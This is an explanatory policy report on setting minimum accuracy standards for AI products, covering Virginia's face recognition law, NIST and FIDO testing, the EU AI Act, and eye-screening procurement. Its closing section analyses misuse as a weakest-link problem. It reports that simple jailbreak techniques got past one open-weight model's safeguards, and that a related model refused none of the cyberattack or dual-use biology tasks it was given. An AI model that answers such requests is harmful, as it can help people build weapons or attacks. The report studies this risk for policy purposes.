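In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2031* (2021). A year later the legislature replaced the ban with conditions. Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) permitted 14 uses, such as identifying a crime suspect or a missing person. Police could use only algorithms that NIST had evaluated. An algorithm had to find at least 98 percent of true matches on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" and show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year.

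In *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), the Security Industry Association, a trade body, called the state's facial recognition law the most stringent of its kind in the country. It conceded that NIST had not set up its tests to certify an accuracy standard.

The state's purchasing division had to turn the clause into a list. Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) sets a stricter standard than the law did, requiring 98 percent on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or three of its one-to-many datasets. It names at least 15 approved algorithms from ten developers, including Idemia, Innovatrics and Clearview AI. Those are a small fraction of the 350 or more algorithms that developers have submitted to NIST's one-to-one test, but the list doesn't show how many could meet the standard. Police had to request a review of any algorithm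 not on the list, and a separate state policy excludes some vendors.

### What the wording lets through

The law set no limit on false positives. *From Ban to Approval* (Powers, Simon and Spivack, 2023) criticised this gap, according to Biometric Update's *Studies show US police facial recognition use is advancing*. Lowering the match threshold raises any product's true positive rate, so a rule requiring only a 98 percent true positive rate would approve the British police software at a threshold of 0.70 and reject it at 0.85. At 0.70, a third of the searches for people not in the collection returned a stranger, compared with one in 500 at 0.85.

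The directive doesn't solve this. For one-to-many tests, it relies on rank-one results with a threshold of zero, so a search succeeds if the right person tops the list, however low the score. At that setting, every search returns somebody. In its one-to-one tests, NIST sets a false match rate before it counts misses, so an algorithm approved through those tests has met some limit on false matches. But a force could then run one-to-many searches at a different threshold.

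One argument for leaving false positives out of the minimum is that a cap would ban the candidate lists that detectives often want. Virginia's lawmakers relied on other protections. Police could not cite a match in an affidavit to obtain a warrant, the State Police's model policy had to provide for a second examiner, and misuse was a crime. These rules address what officers do with a false match, which matters more than how often they get one. But the rules work only if officers follow them, and British inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches. A rule could cap false positives for searches that use a threshold and leave candidate lists to the procedural rules.

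The law did not define "minimal", and the directive repeats the word without adding a number. Even the state's own training material got the clause wrong. Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) tells police and prosecutors that the law required 98 percent "across all demographic groups", which the enacted text does not say. Suppose an algorithm finds 99.5 percent of people in three equally large groups and 95.5 percent in a fourth. Its average is 98.5 percent, so it meets the enacted 98 percent minimum, even though people in the fourth group are nine times as likely to be missed. It would fail under the training material's version. Nothing in the statute would help an official decide whether that gap of four percentage points is "minimal".

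The phrase "one or more datasets" has a similar weakness. The best mugshot algorithm finds 99.8 percent of people when it compares mugshots but only 96.7 percent when it matches kiosk photographs against visa photographs, so the world's leading product meets a 98 percent minimum on one dataset and misses it on the other. Requiring 98 percent on every dataset would therefore have excluded every product. A workable rule needs a separate minimum for each kind of photograph, or at least has to name the kind the police will use.

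The 2 percent limit was also lenient by 2026. It allows 200 misses per 10,000 searches for people who are in the database, while the best mugshot algorithm misses about 20. On the search test in which the leading algorithm missed one person in 2,000, the limit would allow 40 times as many misses.

### Almost nobody used it

The evidence from Virginia can't show whether the state's minimum made policing more accurate. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they hadn't used it. Of the other three, two hadn't reported their use because they wanted to protect investigations, and one didn't know it had to report.

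The Virginia State Police had a facial recognition system but made no searches with it. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the force dropped the software in March 2024, and its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that it had not replaced it. Police in Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people, did start using Clearview AI in June 2025, with two employees allowed to run searches, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

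The accuracy rule probably wasn't what kept departments from adopting the technology. Of the 132 that had never considered it, 67 cited money, 57 said they had never thought of it, and eight mentioned the reporting and policy requirements. But the survey's preset answers didn't include the accuracy rule, and a department that never looked into buying would not have encountered it.

### Limits on both errors

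NIST's own guideline for checking people's identity online, SP 800-63A-4 (2025), sets a more precise minimum. When a service compares a live face with the photograph on an identity document before opening an account, the system may wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 pairs of different people and miss no more than one in 100 true matches. When a service searches a whole database, for instance to catch someone enrolling twice, no more than one search in 1,000 may produce a false positive.

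A provider with a weak product can't meet both one-to-one limits by moving the threshold, but the limits aren't especially hard to meet. Iris ID's mid-ranking algorithm missed 1.08 percent of true matches at a false match rate 100 times as strict as the guideline's, so it would probably pass. The minimum therefore excludes weak products and leaves buyers a wide choice.

Under the guideline, products should perform similarly across demographic groups, and providers that find significant differences have to close the gaps and offer redress to the people affected. How well this protects people depends on whether assessors apply the error limits to the average across all users or to each group. The most accurate algorithm of March 2025 met the one-in-10,000 limit overall, so an assessor who checked only the average would pass it, even though its error rate for West African women over 65 was 200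 times the limit.

The guideline's numbers would not suit a police search, because they are meant for opening an account, where a person cooperates with the camera and gets a second attempt. At the guideline's false match rate for one-to-one comparisons, a search of 10,000 faces would also produce one false match on average.

### A minimal and an optimal level

The World Health Organization (WHO) often sets two levels in a target product profile, a document that specifies for developers what a test must do to be useful. Its 2014 profile for a tuberculosis triage test, which is used to decide who needs a more expensive confirmatory test, has a minimal level of 90 percent sensitivity, 70 percent specificity and a price under $2 a test. The optimal level is 95 percent sensitivity, 80 percent specificity and a price under $1.

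The table is based on a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a cough, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The last two rows use results from the seven-country study of chest X-ray software.

| | Cases missed | People without tuberculosis sent for further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal level | 10 | 270 |
| Optimal level | 5 | 180 |
| Best product, at 90% sensitivity | 10 | 239 |
| Weakest product, at 90% sensitivity | 10 | 622 |

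Three of the seven products met the minimal level. None could have met the optimal level, because even the best had a specificity of only 73.5 percent at the easier sensitivity level.

With separate minimal and optimal levels, a health ministry can refuse anything below the minimum today without implying that 90 percent will always be good enough, and developers know in advance what improvement would be worth paying for. If officials instead set a single level at the optimum, clinics get no software, and if they set it at the minimum, the rule doesn't reward better products. Setting two levels takes more evidence and argument, and the upper one has no effect unless buyers act on it, for example by paying more or granting longer contracts.

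### When a minimum makes buyers better off

Economists have studied minimum quality standards mostly for doctors, lawyers and consumer goods. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) assumes that buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so pay a price based on average quality.

Suppose three vendors' products are worth 50, 100 and 150 to a hospital and cost 40, 80 and 115 to supply. If all three are on sale and the hospital can't tell them apart, it pays their average value, 100. The best vendor can't cover its cost of 115 and leaves. The average falls to 75, so the middle vendor leaves too. Only the worst product remains, and each sale creates a gain of 10. If a rule excludes the worst product, the average is 125 and both better vendors stay. One sale by each then creates a total gain of 20 + 35 = 55.

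But a small clinic that could afford only 50 now gets nothing. Leland found that a minimum is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, demand doesn't fall much as the price rises, extra quality is cheap to supply, and buyers place little value on poor products. He also warned that an industry that sets its own minimum will tend to set it too high, because this keeps competitors out.

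Published test scores weaken Leland's argument, because a buyer who can look up quality doesn't need a rule to remove the worst products. Uriel Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) shows that a minimum can help even when buyers can see quality. In his model, vendors keep their products far apart in quality because similar products force them to compete on price. A minimum pushes the worse product closer to the better one. Prices fall relative to quality, and the better vendor improves its product to restore some of the gap.

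The table shows a simple case with two vendors. A buyer's gain is v × quality − price, where v is how much that buyer values quality and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers. Developing a product costs quality² ÷ 2,000, and extra copies are free, which is roughly true of software. All units are arbitrary.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 70 | Minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper product's quality | 48 | 70 | withdrawn |
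| Cheaper product's price | 10 | 14 | – |
| Better product's quality | 253 | 257 | 250 |
| Better product's price | 108 | 100 | 125 |
| Share of buyers who buy | 79% | 80% | 50% |
| Buyers' total gain | 43 | 50 | 31 |
| Vendors' total profit | 26 | 22 | 31 |

In this example, a minimum of 70 leaves every buyer better off, including those who would have bought the better product anyway. At 100, the cheaper vendor can no longer recover its development costs and leaves the market. The remaining vendor, now without competition, raises its price and loses more than a third of the buyers. This happens once the minimum passes about 96, roughly twice the quality of the original cheap product, and a regulator who doesn't know the vendors' costs can't predict that threshold.

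The result also depends on how firms compete. Tommaso Valletti (2000) showed that even a mild minimum lowers total welfare if firms choose quantities rather than prices. Software vendors can sell as many copies as they like, which looks more like Ronnen's case. Vendors that install trained staff and hardware at each site may be closer to Valletti's.

All these models include only gains to buyers and sellers. Someone a shop wrongly stops because of a face recognition error is neither, and the shop has little reason to pay for fewer false alarms. Harm to such people is the stronger economic reason for a minimum in face recognition, and it holds even where buyers know how good the product is. It can also justify a minimum that some buyers can't afford, if the harm they would cause with a poor product outweighs what they would gain from it.

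### Aiming just above the line

A minimum gives a vendor no reason to go far beyond it. Sébastien Houde found that manufacturers in the American refrigerator market bunch their models at the efficiency level needed for the Energy Star label. The same could happen with an approved list like Virginia's, which gives no scores, so a product at 98.1 percent looks the same as one at 99.9. Ronnen's better vendor improves because buyers can see the difference, which they can't do with such a list.

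Publishing the scores next to the pass mark takes very little work, since NIST already has them. The Virginia directive advises police to look for the best algorithm for their use, which is sensible but leaves the work to each department. Bunching just above the minimum is also less of a problem than it sounds if the minimum is set at the right level, because a vendor that moves from 90 to 98.1 percent in order to pass has made the kind of improvement the rule was meant to produce.

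### When the number gets old

If errors in NIST's tests keep halving every two years, the distance between a fixed limit and the best product grows as follows:

limit ÷ best error after t years = limit ÷ best error at the start × 2^(t ÷ 2)

Virginia's 2 percent limit was ten times the best mugshot algorithm's miss rate in 2026. If the best miss rate halves every two years, the limit would have been about 2.5 times the best when the law passed in 2022. At that pace, a limit that starts at twice the best system's error reaches 64 times after ten years. If officials reset it to twice the best every two years, it never exceeds four times, and if they reset it every four years, it peaks at eight.

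The growing gap between a fixed minimum and what good products can do isn't always a fault. If lawmakers chose 2 percent because they judged that much error tolerable, it is as tolerable in 2026 as it was in 2022. But if they chose it because good products could achieve it at the time, that reason is out of date. The rule should state the reason so that reviewers can tell whether better technology justifies changing the number. How quickly a minimum becomes outdated also depends on the field. WHO's minimal level for tuberculosis triage dates from 2014, and in 2026 fewer than half the X-ray products tested could meet it.

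Scheduled revision is the usual reply, and Virginia had a version of it: its act would expire on 1 July 2026 unless the legislature renewed it. The yearly NIST results only checked whether products met the 98 percent minimum, not whether the minimum had kept up with progress. Lawmakers had ordered a report by November 2025 on accuracy across demographic groups, but the Department of Criminal Justice Services had no searches to analyse and so made no recommendations. The act lapsed, and by July the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* showed the 2021 ban restored for campus police. The 2021 act had also covered local police but never the State Police, so the one force with statewide reach no longer has to meet an accuracy minimum under this law.

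An expiry date ensures that lawmakers notice when a limit is out of date, but the rule can lapse if they have no new information for setting another. They could instead keep the old limit in force until officials publish a new one, or have it tighten by a set amount every two years unless officials stop it. The first option lets a lazy regulator leave the old limit in place. The second requires a forecast, and if progress slows, the limit could become too strict for any product on sale to meet.

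## How do buyers and certifiers handle products that differ and change?

After a legislature or purchasing office sets a minimum, someone has to find out which products meet it, on whose test cases, and for how long. Buyers' five main tools are public benchmarks, certificates, side-by-side tests of rival products, contract requirements, and retesting when a product changes. A buyer who relies only on a benchmark or certificate can still get a weak product.

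### A public benchmark as a first filter

A buyer of face recognition can start with NIST's results, which are free. When NIST published its 2018 search results, Grother warned of a "very wide spread of capability" across the industry and told buyers to consider accuracy when choosing new software. A buyer can use the tables to rule out the weakest entries in an hour. But the tables don't show how the remaining products perform on the buyer's photographs or at the buyer's threshold, and they omit companies that never entered.

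NIST does not offer its tests as certification or as advice on what to buy. Developers who take part agree that if they publicise their results, they will state that NIST is not endorsing a product. This caution is reasonable because NIST runs matching software on its own photographs, without the customer's cameras, operators or settings, and the version tested may not be the one the company sells. NIST also sets no pass mark for buyers. Any single mark would be wrong for most of them, because a miss rate that is harmless on a phone lock could be unacceptable at a border.

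The age of a score also matters. By 2021 a developer could submit a new algorithm every four months, and NIST (2021) had dropped algorithms submitted before June 2018 from its tables, though they remained in archived editions. An owner of older software may therefore have to look up a score from years ago. In his June 2026 talk, Grother advised owners to refresh old algorithms.

Public benchmarks can also pause. NIST put its face and iris tests on hold in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. New search results were out by August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security advertised its ranking in them. A law that requires new NIST scores every year, as Virginia's did, needs a provision for such gaps.

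### A certificate with a pass mark

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords, certifies software that compares a selfie with the face on an identity document. Banks and other services use such software to open accounts remotely. An accredited laboratory tests each product on volunteers and counts false accepts (a stranger passes), false rejects (the genuine person fails) and successful attacks with fakes such as masks, photographs and deepfake videos. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets these limits:

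| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers for the error rates | 25 | 100 |
| False accepts | 1% | 0.033% |
| False rejects, photographed document | 7% | 7% |
| False rejects, face image read from the document's chip | 7% | 5% |
| Fakes accepted, for any one type of fake | 7% | 7% |
| Fakes accepted, all types together | 4% | 4% |

For the first two kinds of error, the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval must fall below the limit. FIDO expects vendors to aim well inside the limits so that an unlucky test doesn't fail them.

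The size of the test limits what the certificate can show. One hundred volunteers form 4,950 pairs of different people. If no pair produces a false accept, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.5 ÷ 4,950, or 0.03 percent, so a test of this size could hardly support a stricter limit than Level 2's. Level 1 uses only 300 pairs, and a product that truly accepted one stranger in 1,000 would get through all of them without an error about three times in four (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74). Level 1 vendors must also supply their own evidence that the false accept rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The laboratory checks that its results don't contradict this, but results from 300 pairs seldom could.

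Certified products still differ widely. Of two products on FIDO Alliance's public list with the same Level 1 certificate for photographed documents, iProov's rejected 0.14 percent of genuine users and Candour's rejected 4.40 percent. Candour's product had no false accepts, compared with 0.021 percent for iProov's, so part of the gap may come from a stricter threshold, which each vendor chooses and must keep fixed during the test. A third vendor, Aware, had no false rejects in its test, according to Biometric Update. Certification screens out products with gross errors or poor defences against fakes. FIDO also publishes the measured rates, so buyers can see much of the remaining variation, except for vendors that keep their certificates confidential.

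### Measuring differences between groups

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets out how to measure and report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. It separates categories, such as gender, from traits that vary continuously, such as age or skin lightness. Testers can report a difference in several ways, including summarising all the groups' rates in one figure, such as the Gini coefficient, or comparing each group with a fixed benchmark. The standard sets no limit on how large a difference may be, so a vendor can comply with it and still report a very large one.

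FIDO's own group test is optional and requires 245 volunteers. FIDO chose the benchmark method for it because each group has only about 50 volunteers. The false reject rate must stay below 6 percent in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. FIDO used simulations to set that limit so that a group no different from the others would rarely fail by chance.

This test has two gaps. First, a product could wrongly reject 0.5 percent of one group and 5 percent of another, ten times the rate, and still pass. Second, the test doesn't measure false accepts, where Grother and colleagues found much larger differences between groups than in false rejects. It leaves them out because 50 people per group are too few to measure an error that happens once in 10,000 comparisons, which requires a very large photograph collection like NIST's.

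### Certification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will make certification a legal condition for selling high-risk systems in the EU. The provider has to run a quality management system, document how it built and tested the product, and show that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Article 43 sets out who checks this work:

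- For most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider checks itself.
- For biometric systems such as remote face identification, the provider may check itself only if it has fully applied official European standards. Otherwise an independent "notified body" examines the system. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority takes that role.
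- For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the existing approval process takes in the Act's requirements.

Software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, like the products FIDO certifies, is outside the biometric category.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting an error rate, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. Certification will therefore probably exclude products whose makers can't document their performance, but leave most of the differences in performance among the rest. The declared figures may help buyers compare products, though each provider will usually have measured its own product on its own data.

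The standards that would define "appropriate" more precisely are late. The Commission wanted them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until October 2025. The amending regulation of July 2026 then postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, a buyer can't expect a seller to have a certificate under these rules.

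### A head-to-head test on the buyer's own patients

The CE mark for medical devices is older, and diabetic eye screening shows how little a buyer can learn from it. Fajtl and colleagues identified 54 vendors of eye-screening software for the London test and excluded 32 because they lacked the required certificate. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review published by the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, later compared the eight tested products with human graders. It found that EyeArt, Eyecheckup and NEC were about as sensitive as people for referable disease, across age and ethnic groups, and that the other five were not. All eight products held the certificate or were waiting for it, so certification had not separated the three from the five.

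The reviewers add that the London comparison favoured the first human grader, so some of the five may be better than they look. But they also rated two of the seven algorithms in the American veterans' study below human graders, and those too had regulatory approval or were in clinical use.

A head-to-head test picks up differences between products because it runs every product on the same patients and within the buyer's own routine. The London team first sent each vendor 1,000 old screening visits, without the human grades, so that the vendor could adapt its software. The vendor then supplied a packaged copy, which the researchers ran on the same visits. They went on to the main test only when the output matched what the vendor got on its own machines, because a faulty installation could otherwise be mistaken for a bad product. The test doesn't cover companies that don't take part, which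 here were 17 of the 25 invited.

The results did not settle what the NHS should buy. Rudnicka calls the systems safe for the NHS, six of the eight products meet the 85 percent sensitivity that the English programme expects of human graders, and the national reviewers accept three. (The programme has no separate standard for proliferative disease, as Retinal Physician notes.) These verdicts apply different standards to the same figures, which is a good argument for a rule proposed in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, that researchers should set and register the required performance before the test, as they do for a drug trial.

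In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading. Its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) opened a consultation, which ran until 3 August, on the conclusion that the better products could go into a trial in working NHS services. The software would either replace the first human grader or sort the images before that grader sees them. People would still check everything it flagged, plus a sample of what it cleared. Today, when people do the first grading, that sample is 10 percent. At that size, it would miss about nine in ten of the images the software wrongly cleared. The reviewers suggest a larger sample, at least for a while.

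The trial would also have to show what the software saves. Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease* argues that commissioners can't adopt technology that adds cost without improving results or reducing staff workload. The reviewers found no UK study of cost-effectiveness published since 2020. The three products they accepted also flag more healthy people than human graders do, which reduces any savings.

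Scotland's screening service already uses iGradingM for the first stage of grading, although the reviewers judged it less sensitive than human graders. That comparison counted any retinopathy, including mild disease that needs no referral, so it was harsher than the one used for the English candidates. Even so, England requires new systems to perform well against human graders, while Scotland still uses an older system with a weaker result.

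### What testing costs, and who can afford it

In London, between 96 and 460 days passed from the invitation to a working, verified installation. The table shows where the time went.

| Stage | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling the vendor | 1 day | – | 69 days |
| Preparing the software | 48 days | 121 days | 269 days |
| Checking and fixing it | 8 days | 101 days | 218 days |
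| Processing the images | 13.5 hours | – | 105 days |

Running copies in parallel cut the longest processing time to 15 days, but vendors and researchers spent most of the time on software problems. NHS data rules required the products to run offline, which several vendors had not designed for, and no common interface existed. The hospital also had to buy a server, commission a security assessment and get its data protection plan approved. Fajtl and colleagues think a secure cloud service would have avoided many of these problems.

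For smaller buyers, having too few serious cases is a harder problem than cost. About 1 percent of the London visits showed proliferative disease, so a programme with 10,000 visits a year would see about 100 cases. Fajtl and colleagues calculate that if a product found 96 of those 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 90.0 to 98.9 percent. Six of the eight London products have rates inside that range, so after a year of careful testing the programme still couldn't tell most of them apart on the disease that matters most. The London team needed about 200,000 visits to get similar precision for every ethnic group.

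Shared testing solves this by pooling cases. The team behind the London platform also wants to run approved algorithms centrally. In Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, Rudnicka describes a national service where screening centres would upload images and get results back, so that no centre had to build its own system. Certification also shares testing, since a vendor can use one certificate for many customers, according to FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ*. The vendor hires the laboratory for that certification, whereas public bodies and charities funded the London test, so certification is cheaper for buyers but gives a weaker guarantee of independence.

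The main objection to shared testing is that results from one place may not hold in another, as OphtAI's change of rank between London and Tanzania showed. A national service would also spread a single mistake to every centre, whereas separate purchases might confine it to a few.

A small buyer can still check a good deal locally, because common errors take few cases to measure. Among 1,000 visits, about 650 people would have no visible disease, and a false positive rate of 26 percent measured on them would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish most of the London products, whose rates ran from 4 to 61 percent. So it makes sense for clinics to pool the testing for rare, serious misses and for each clinic to measure false alarms and workload on its own patients. A clinic could do its part in weeks if a shared platform had already handled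 installation.

UK practice may change soon. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a doctor-led commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

### Contract terms on accuracy, upgrades and exit

A test measures a product's performance on the day of the test, and a contract can require the vendor to maintain that performance. The accuracy clause needs to specify the false positive and false negative rates, the threshold, the kind of data and who does the measuring. If the British police had obtained only a warranty that their software would find 99 percent of true matches, the supplier could have met it in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.80, despite the high false positive rate for Black women at that setting.

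US federal agencies have some of the most detailed purchasing rules. One of two memoranda that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, on the use of AI, covers "high-impact" systems, which are those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system in a way that reflects real conditions before they deploy it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If the vendor won't show them the model, they have to test it by querying it and examining the answers. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

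The other memorandum covers purchasing and applies to contracts put out to tender from about October 2025. It tells agencies to describe the result they want and measure whether they get it, to test proposed products where they can, and to write continued monitoring into the contract. Vendors should give notice before they add new AI features. To make it easier to switch vendors, contracts should let the agency take its data and models elsewhere and should make prices transparent. For face recognition, an exit clause should also ensure that the buyer keeps the original photographs, since templates rarely work in a new vendor's system.

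OMB added a third memorandum, on language models, in December 2025. It requires agencies to commit vendors by contract to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to obtain documents such as a summary of the model and its acceptable use policy. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these principles, the executive order behind the memorandum makes the vendor pay for removing the model. Neither April memorandum attaches an exit term this strong to an ordinary error rate.

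None of the three sets an accuracy figure or tells agencies to buy the best product. Two agencies could fully comply with all three and buy systems from opposite ends of the vendor range, provided each had tested its own and found it good enough. Such terms can prevent what happened at Rite Aid, which never asked whether its software worked.

### Retesting after a version change

A certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. The FIDO Alliance (2024) therefore prints the version on each certificate, and its face verification certificates expire after three years. Under its separate policy for biometric components such as fingerprint sensors, the requirements depend on the change. If a software change doesn't affect matching, the vendor submits a written justification. If it does affect matching and the sensor is the same, the laboratory runs the new version on data from the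 earlier test, provided that the vendor has never had those data and so couldn't have tuned the software to them. A hardware change that affects performance requires a full new certification.

Much depends on who classifies the change, and under these rules the vendor writes the first analysis. The AI Act has a similar weakness. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but excludes changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The UK reviewers noted that most eye-screening products get regular updates, some of which may alter the algorithm, and recommended continuous monitoring instead of relying on the original result. Continuous monitoring is even more important for chatbots, whose models can change overnight.

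Buyers can do much of the checking themselves by keeping a private set of past cases and running the old and new versions of a product on it. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 known cases of disease and the new one finds 935. If the two versions had been tested on different sets of 1,000 patients, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.04 points, and a gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance (z = 1.4). When both are tested on the same patients, only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. If the new version missed 20 cases that the old one found, and found five that the old one missed, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points and z rises to 3.0. The buyer would then have good grounds to refuse the update, if the contract allows it. Before refusing, the buyer would need to check the new version's threshold, because a vendor that has changed its scoring scale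 may also have changed the balance between misses and false alarms.

Retesting shows whether a product has gotten worse, but not whether its rivals have improved. If errors keep halving every two years, as they have in NIST's face recognition tests, the leading product at the end of a three-year certificate would make only about 35 percent as many errors as the leader at the start. To find out whether its product has fallen behind, a buyer has to check the benchmark again, and preferably run a new head-to-head test, before renewing the contract.

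## Does the answer change when one weak system can harm everyone?

Most AI errors harm people only where the system is in use, so benchmarks, certificates and contracts help individual buyers. A hospital that tests its eye-screening software carefully protects its own patients, even if the hospital in the next town buys something much worse. Careful buying no longer protects people when someone who wants a harmful answer can choose which system to ask. A person who wants help with a biological weapon won't give up when the best-guarded chatbot refuses, but will try others. A city is therefore no safer from that person if all its hospitals and offices use the best-guarded chatbot.

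### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the general problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, looked at public goods, which a whole community shares, and asked how people's separate contributions combine. Economists had traditionally added them up, but he pointed out that two other rules are also important in practice:

- summation: total = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
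- weakest link: total = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- best shot: total = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Household electricity savings add up. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The search for a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem, because one success is enough for everybody.

The harm from wrong matches in face recognition adds up across products. In the example with five invented products, E handled 15 percent of the checks and caused 40 percent of the false alarms, and a product that nobody used would have caused none. By contrast, protection against a would-be weapon-maker is only as strong as the least protected model that knows enough to help. A small, old chatbot that agrees to everything but gets the chemistry wrong doesn't make anyone less safe. The least protected capable model may be an excellent product in every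 other respect.

The two cases differ more in who picks the system than in how severe the harm is. A shop picks the face matcher that flags a passer-by, whereas a teenager who wants to buy alcohol online can look for a shop with a weak age check. Age-estimation products differ so much that a teenager turned away by one website has good reason to try others. A fraudster can likewise look for the bank with the laxest selfie check. Most harm from chatbots, such as unsafe medical advice, falls on people who weren't looking for a bad answer, and that harm adds up as wrong matches do.

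### Nine guarded models and one unguarded one

Suppose ten models are equally capable of helping with a weapon. Nine of them answer 2 percent of such requests and the tenth answers 90 percent. An attacker who puts a request to all ten fails only if every model refuses. If the refusals are independent, then:

chance of an answer = 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.10 = 91.7%

| | Average across the ten models | Chance that at least one answers |
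|---|---|---|
| Nine guarded, one unguarded | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| The nine improve from 2% to 0.2% | 9.2% | 90.2% |
| The unguarded model improves to 2% | 2.0% | 18.3% |

If nine companies made their safeguards ten times better, the attacker's chance of success would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, while bringing the unguarded model up to their current level would reduce it by 73 points. If the unguarded model has only 1 percent of users, the use-weighted average success rate drops to a reassuring 2.9 percent, but the attacker's chance is still 91.7 percent.

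Real refusals aren't independent, because models tend to refuse the same requests. If all the models ranked requests in the same order and differed only in where they started refusing, the attacker's chance would be 90 percent with the unguarded model and 2 percent without it, a sharper contrast than in the example. But the example exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because some would-be attackers are lazy or badly informed and ask whichever chatbot they already have. For them, the average is the right measure, and guarding popular models stops some of them.

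Something close to the example has already happened in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in 2026, can build working attacks on software without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and a test limited to simple techniques doesn't show how Claude would fare against a patient expert. But the nonprofit SaferAI found a similar weakness in Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

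### Rules that begin with the most capable models

Most rules against catastrophic misuse apply first to the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of these models have extra duties, which they can meet by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only five to 15 providers would have these duties. They read the Act as covering risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to raise it or find another measure.

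While only a few companies can build models with a particular dangerous ability, a rule that covers those companies covers every model that has it, so it hardly matters whether the rule is calibrated to the best systems or the weakest dangerous ones. The choice matters once other companies catch up. A threshold that rises with the frontier exempts their models just as they acquire the abilities that worried regulators a year earlier, even though the existence of better models doesn't make those abilities any less dangerous.

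The chairs had practical reasons for their position. A fixed compute threshold would cover hundreds of models, many of them harmless, and the chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to just 100 people. A threshold based on what a model can do, which they also suggest exploring, would fit weakest-link harm better, provided it didn't rise every time the leading models improved. OpenAI already separates its own policy from the legal definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's internal Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute thresholds in the way that its legal compliance document does.

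### Two kinds of relief in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses several reference points. Signatories must often use methods that are at least "state of the art". They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. These tiers work like fixed minimums, except that each company sets its own. Two other clauses ease a company's duties based on how its model compares with another.

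The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the same systemic risk. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, but a similarly safe model is exempt. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such a model can skip the outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists it as an exception to the duty to publish summaries. The reference must be a model already shown to comply with the code. The provider has to show the EU's AI Office that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks and have similar characteristics, such as architecture. Companies rarely have such details about a rival's model, so the exemption mostly helps them with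 later versions of their own models.

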